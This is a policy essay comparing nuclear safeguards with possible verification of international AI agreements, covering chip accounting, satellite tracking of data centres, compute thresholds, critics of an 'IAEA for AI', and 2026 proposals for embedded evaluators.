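If chips were missing from a data centre, the usual explanation would be that they had broken. If 5 per cent of 100,000 chips fail each year (an invented rate), 5,000 chips leave the building legitimately. An operator could divert working chips by calling them faulty, unless somebody checks that the chips were broken and reached the manufacturer or a scrapyard. A nuclear inspector is likely to think of this risk early, because nuclear plants also write off material as waste.

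Undeclared data centres are harder to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments combine aerial images with visits to suspect sites, and that inspectors search declared buildings for hidden rooms. They warn that visits will be less effective if companies learn to spread training over many small sites. Whistleblower protection and records of who has owned each chip would still help in that case.

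Agreeing on checks for AI could take a long time. The IAEA was about thirteen years old when its members settled the model agreement on inspections, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper suggests trial inspections of only the largest data centres, with protection for trade secrets.

### Traces and public information

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the dust for particles of nuclear material. Even years later, a single particle can show that a plant enriched uranium further than the State admitted.

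Training an AI model leaves no such dust. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared images promising for finding hidden data centres, because the chips give off a lot of heat, and also suggests checking electricity use and customs records. Inspectors could use these methods to decide where to go. But the heat looks the same whether the computers are training a model or rendering a film, and it disappears after somebody switches them off.

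Even good physical evidence can be disputed. In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive material from the first Soviet nuclear test, but analysts disagreed about whether it came from a weapon, and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years (Panda, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). If a laboratory made an AI breakthrough, other countries might have no physical sample to analyze.

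Krawec considers public information the best fit for checks on AI. The IAEA's database searches the web for chosen keywords and adds new articles, papers, photos and posts twice a day. Software tags each item and estimates its relevance, then an analyst confirms or discards it. This review takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company.

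Krawec, who has IAEA experience, has also tried out part of this approach on the AI industry. She contributed to a public map of large data centres by the research group Epoch AI and describes the method in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

One of her examples is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and in August the steelwork still looked incomplete. The builder may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a reader of the press release would have thought construction was several months further along than it was.

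The other example is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company had sought permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove some, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Anyone flying over could count the turbines because they stood outside, but the chips were indoors.

Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, and it put Colossus at about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figures were 300 megawatts and 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Epoch's range corresponds to about 133,000 to 333,000 chips. Satellite images can show whether a building exists and roughly how big it is, but inspectors would have to go inside to count the chips.

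### What inspectors could count

The IAEA plans its inspections around a unit called a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The agency also has timeliness goals for how soon it should detect that such an amount has gone missing. The usual goals are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that hasn't been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for material such as low-enriched uranium. They are based on how long a State would need to turn the material into part of a weapon.

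To see whether anything is missing, the IAEA uses a simple balance:

missing = (opening stock + received) − (shipped + closing stock)

The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason the IAEA also uses cameras and seals.

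The same balance would work better for chips. They can be counted one by one, and manufacturers can give each one a serial number, so there is no measurement error. The difficulty is deciding how many chips are enough to matter.

One possible answer starts from the amount of computing used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A leading chip from 2023 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though in practice a company might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so reaching the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

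| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 1 month |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days |

The table assumes that chips work together equally well at every scale, which is not quite true, but it is still useful to inspectors. Somebody who diverted 1,000 chips would need years to train a model of this size, so small losses from one data centre would be tolerable. But 1,000 chips from each of a hundred data centres could train one in a month, if the people who took them could connect them.

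It also shows that chips need a different unit from plutonium. A State uses up plutonium when it makes a weapon, but a company can use the same chips for another model the following month. Inspectors would therefore have to limit the number of chips multiplied by time, so they would also need records of what the chips were doing.

They would also need a conversion table, since newer chips do more computation. That is manageable, because the IAEA already sets different amounts for plutonium and uranium.

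Better training methods would cause more trouble. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 of the chips above, so after t years the number needed for the same ability would be

32,000 / 2ᵗ

or about 4,000 after three years and 1,000 after five. By then, a company that had no interest in frontier AI might own enough chips. The physics behind the 8 kg of plutonium doesn't change in this way. Panda makes a similar objection in his essay. Nature largely settles what a significant quantity of plutonium is, but the danger of an AI model also depends on data, training methods and design.

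Counting chips loses most of its value once training is over. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the balance 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original and every chip in place. The thief might need only about 16 chips to run the copy.

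A chip count could support a limit on training very large models, and possibly a limit on how many copies someone runs, but it can't show who has a model or whether its developer has turned off a safety feature.

Timeliness is just as hard to apply to AI. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the dangerous step in AI could conceivably take hours, minutes or seconds, that it might take months, and that nobody knows yet. Monthly visits would be reasonable for monitoring a long training run but useless for stopping a copy of the model from leaving overnight.

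### The case against the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn think the whole comparison is misleading. They describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. In their view, AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced ones to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own.

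They also point out that a first nuclear weapon, even a crude one, changes a country's position at once, while AI becomes useful gradually, so a slightly worse model is still worth having. They acknowledge that superintelligence might be an exception but call it an unproven concept.

Klyman and Piliero stress that AI has no clear line between civilian and military uses, since the same system might help design a medicine or a poison. They also note that companies built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. They see little hope of containing open-weight models.

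The objection about private ownership is the weakest of these, since inspectors already check privately owned chemical plants. The civil–military line is also less sharp in the nuclear field than Klyman and Piliero suggest, which makes the IAEA's job much harder. They say that reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but Japan has reprocessed fuel for its civil power programme under IAEA safeguards.

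When value increases gradually, a limit is harder to choose but not necessarily harder to check. Governments have agreed on limits for missiles and bombers, even though one more or less makes little difference.

The most serious problem is that models are easy to copy, so checks have to come before a model exists or while its developer still controls it. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find diverted material years later and ask for it back, but nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

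The critics partly disagree about chips. Horowitz and Kahn expect controls to buy time at most. Klyman and Piliero consider computing power the one part of AI that governments can control, because few countries make the best chips. Brundage goes further and thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since one Taiwanese company makes most advanced chips and one Dutch company makes the machines it needs.

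Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the one for civil aviation, while Klyman and Piliero want agreements on behaviour. For example, Klyman and Piliero would adapt the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea so that countries notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. Such a notice is a declaration, so somebody would still need to check whether it was true.

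### How well the nuclear system has worked

The comparison may also overstate how well nuclear nonproliferation institutions have worked. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. Digi24 attributes much of this to pressure, force and luck. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, and Israel bombed facilities in Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland ended theirs largely because of the cost.

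India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built nuclear weapons anyway. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that rules and pressure could hinder a country, but that one willing to make the necessary sacrifices would probably succeed eventually.

Iran is the clearest current example. In September 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that his inspectors had done no field verification there for more than six months, except for one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June. The agency's last estimate before the attacks of June 2025 was that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, containing roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency usually aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity of such material within a month.

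Iran is weak evidence against inspection, because the IAEA measured the stockpile while it had access. But inspection depends on access, which a government can withdraw in a day. Brundage, writing during the 2025 bombing of Iran, observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, and that this didn't prevent the war. Governments still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which no measurement could settle.

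An AI agreement would have the same weak points. Brundage expects that inspectors could monitor the ten largest data centres, but that monitoring the top 100 would be much harder, and the top 1,000 harder still. Inspectors might also know exactly how many chips a company had but not what its managers had decided to do with them. Governments should therefore agree in advance on what happens if inspectors lose access. For example, chip exports to the country could stop after a fixed number of days, which would be more automatic than anything governments agreed on for nuclear inspections.

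Brundage still supports an IAEA for AI. He thinks common minimum standards, checked by people all sides trust, would give competitors some confidence that nobody was abandoning basic precautions.

### Borrowing the methods without the treaty

Krawec replies that the critics usually reject the IAEA as an organisation, but that its individual tools can be useful separately. This seems right, at least for the simpler tools. Counting a random sample of chips or comparing a press release with a photograph does not require an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

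*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) is more ambitious and argues that there are workable ways to verify international agreements on AI. The hard cases include mobile devices such as weapons, for which detailed rules face severe political obstacles. Harack recommends doing research now so that checks will cost less and expose fewer secrets if governments ever want them.

On 10 February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, put the question to more than 60 people from government, industry and research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the meeting. Participants doubted that anyone could create an AI version of the whole nonproliferation regime. They thought smaller agreements, voluntary commitments and regular meetings between experts were more plausible.

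They also complained that people discuss "AI" as if it were one thing, and advised naming the system, its function and the human role before judging the risk. Inspectors would recognise the need to be specific, because they can verify that a building contains no more than 50,000 chips but can't verify a promise to develop AI responsibly.

In the essay, Panda also suggests vetting people who run powerful AI systems in sensitive places. The US military screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons for reliability and keeps checking them afterwards. The programme has had lapses, but Panda considers the principle sound. At an AI company, it would apply first to the few employees who can copy a model's parameters, since counting chips doesn't help guard against copying.

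Most of the meeting was about AI in nuclear command systems, so its conclusions on verification are brief. They are also the views of people in Washington. A Chinese or Indian group might have worried more about who would do the inspecting.

### Whether inspectors have shaped the steps of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require this by law, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also supported closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also working on a joint oversight body, according to Teleamazonas' *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google buscan crear organismo de supervisión* (2026).

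The main step between governments was an AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in late September, after President Trump received President Xi in Washington. It includes a channel for reporting AI incidents.

It is unclear whether former inspectors or other nonproliferation specialists contributed to any of this. The Business Times and Teleamazonas don't mention any in their accounts of the companies' plans, and neither does Hürriyet Daily News in its report on the UN debate and the Trump–Xi talks. They may have advised privately, and a news agency would have little reason to name them. Their documented influence is more modest and consists of work like Krawec's.

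In the near term, inspectors' advice would be most useful for the embedded evaluators. The IAEA has kept inspectors at some large plants around the clock, so it has dealt with the problem of inspectors growing too close to the people they check. It pays its inspectors itself and rotates them. A State may object to a particular inspector, but the IAEA can refer repeated refusals to its Board of Governors. The inspectors send their findings to its headquarters in Vienna, where other staff help draw the conclusions.

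A company that hosts evaluators should have to say who pays them, who can remove them, and whether they may report a problem without its approval. If the company controls all three, the evaluators are closer to consultants than inspectors.

The details also matter in another of Amodei's proposals, which is for Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones. An inspector would first ask when the period starts, since a company could delay calling a model finished, and then how anyone could tell which model wrote a given piece of training data. An evaluator inside the company could compare its computing records with its declarations, but those records wouldn't show a copy of the model running elsewhere.

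Krawec's idea of an international research programme on verification would be a modest beginning for the US–China dialogue. She suggests placing it within an existing body, perhaps the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI. China isn't a member, so a neutral host such as the VCDNP might suit both governments better. They could start with a trial at one ordinary data centre in each country, where a mixed team looks for 300 declared chips and records everything that goes wrong.
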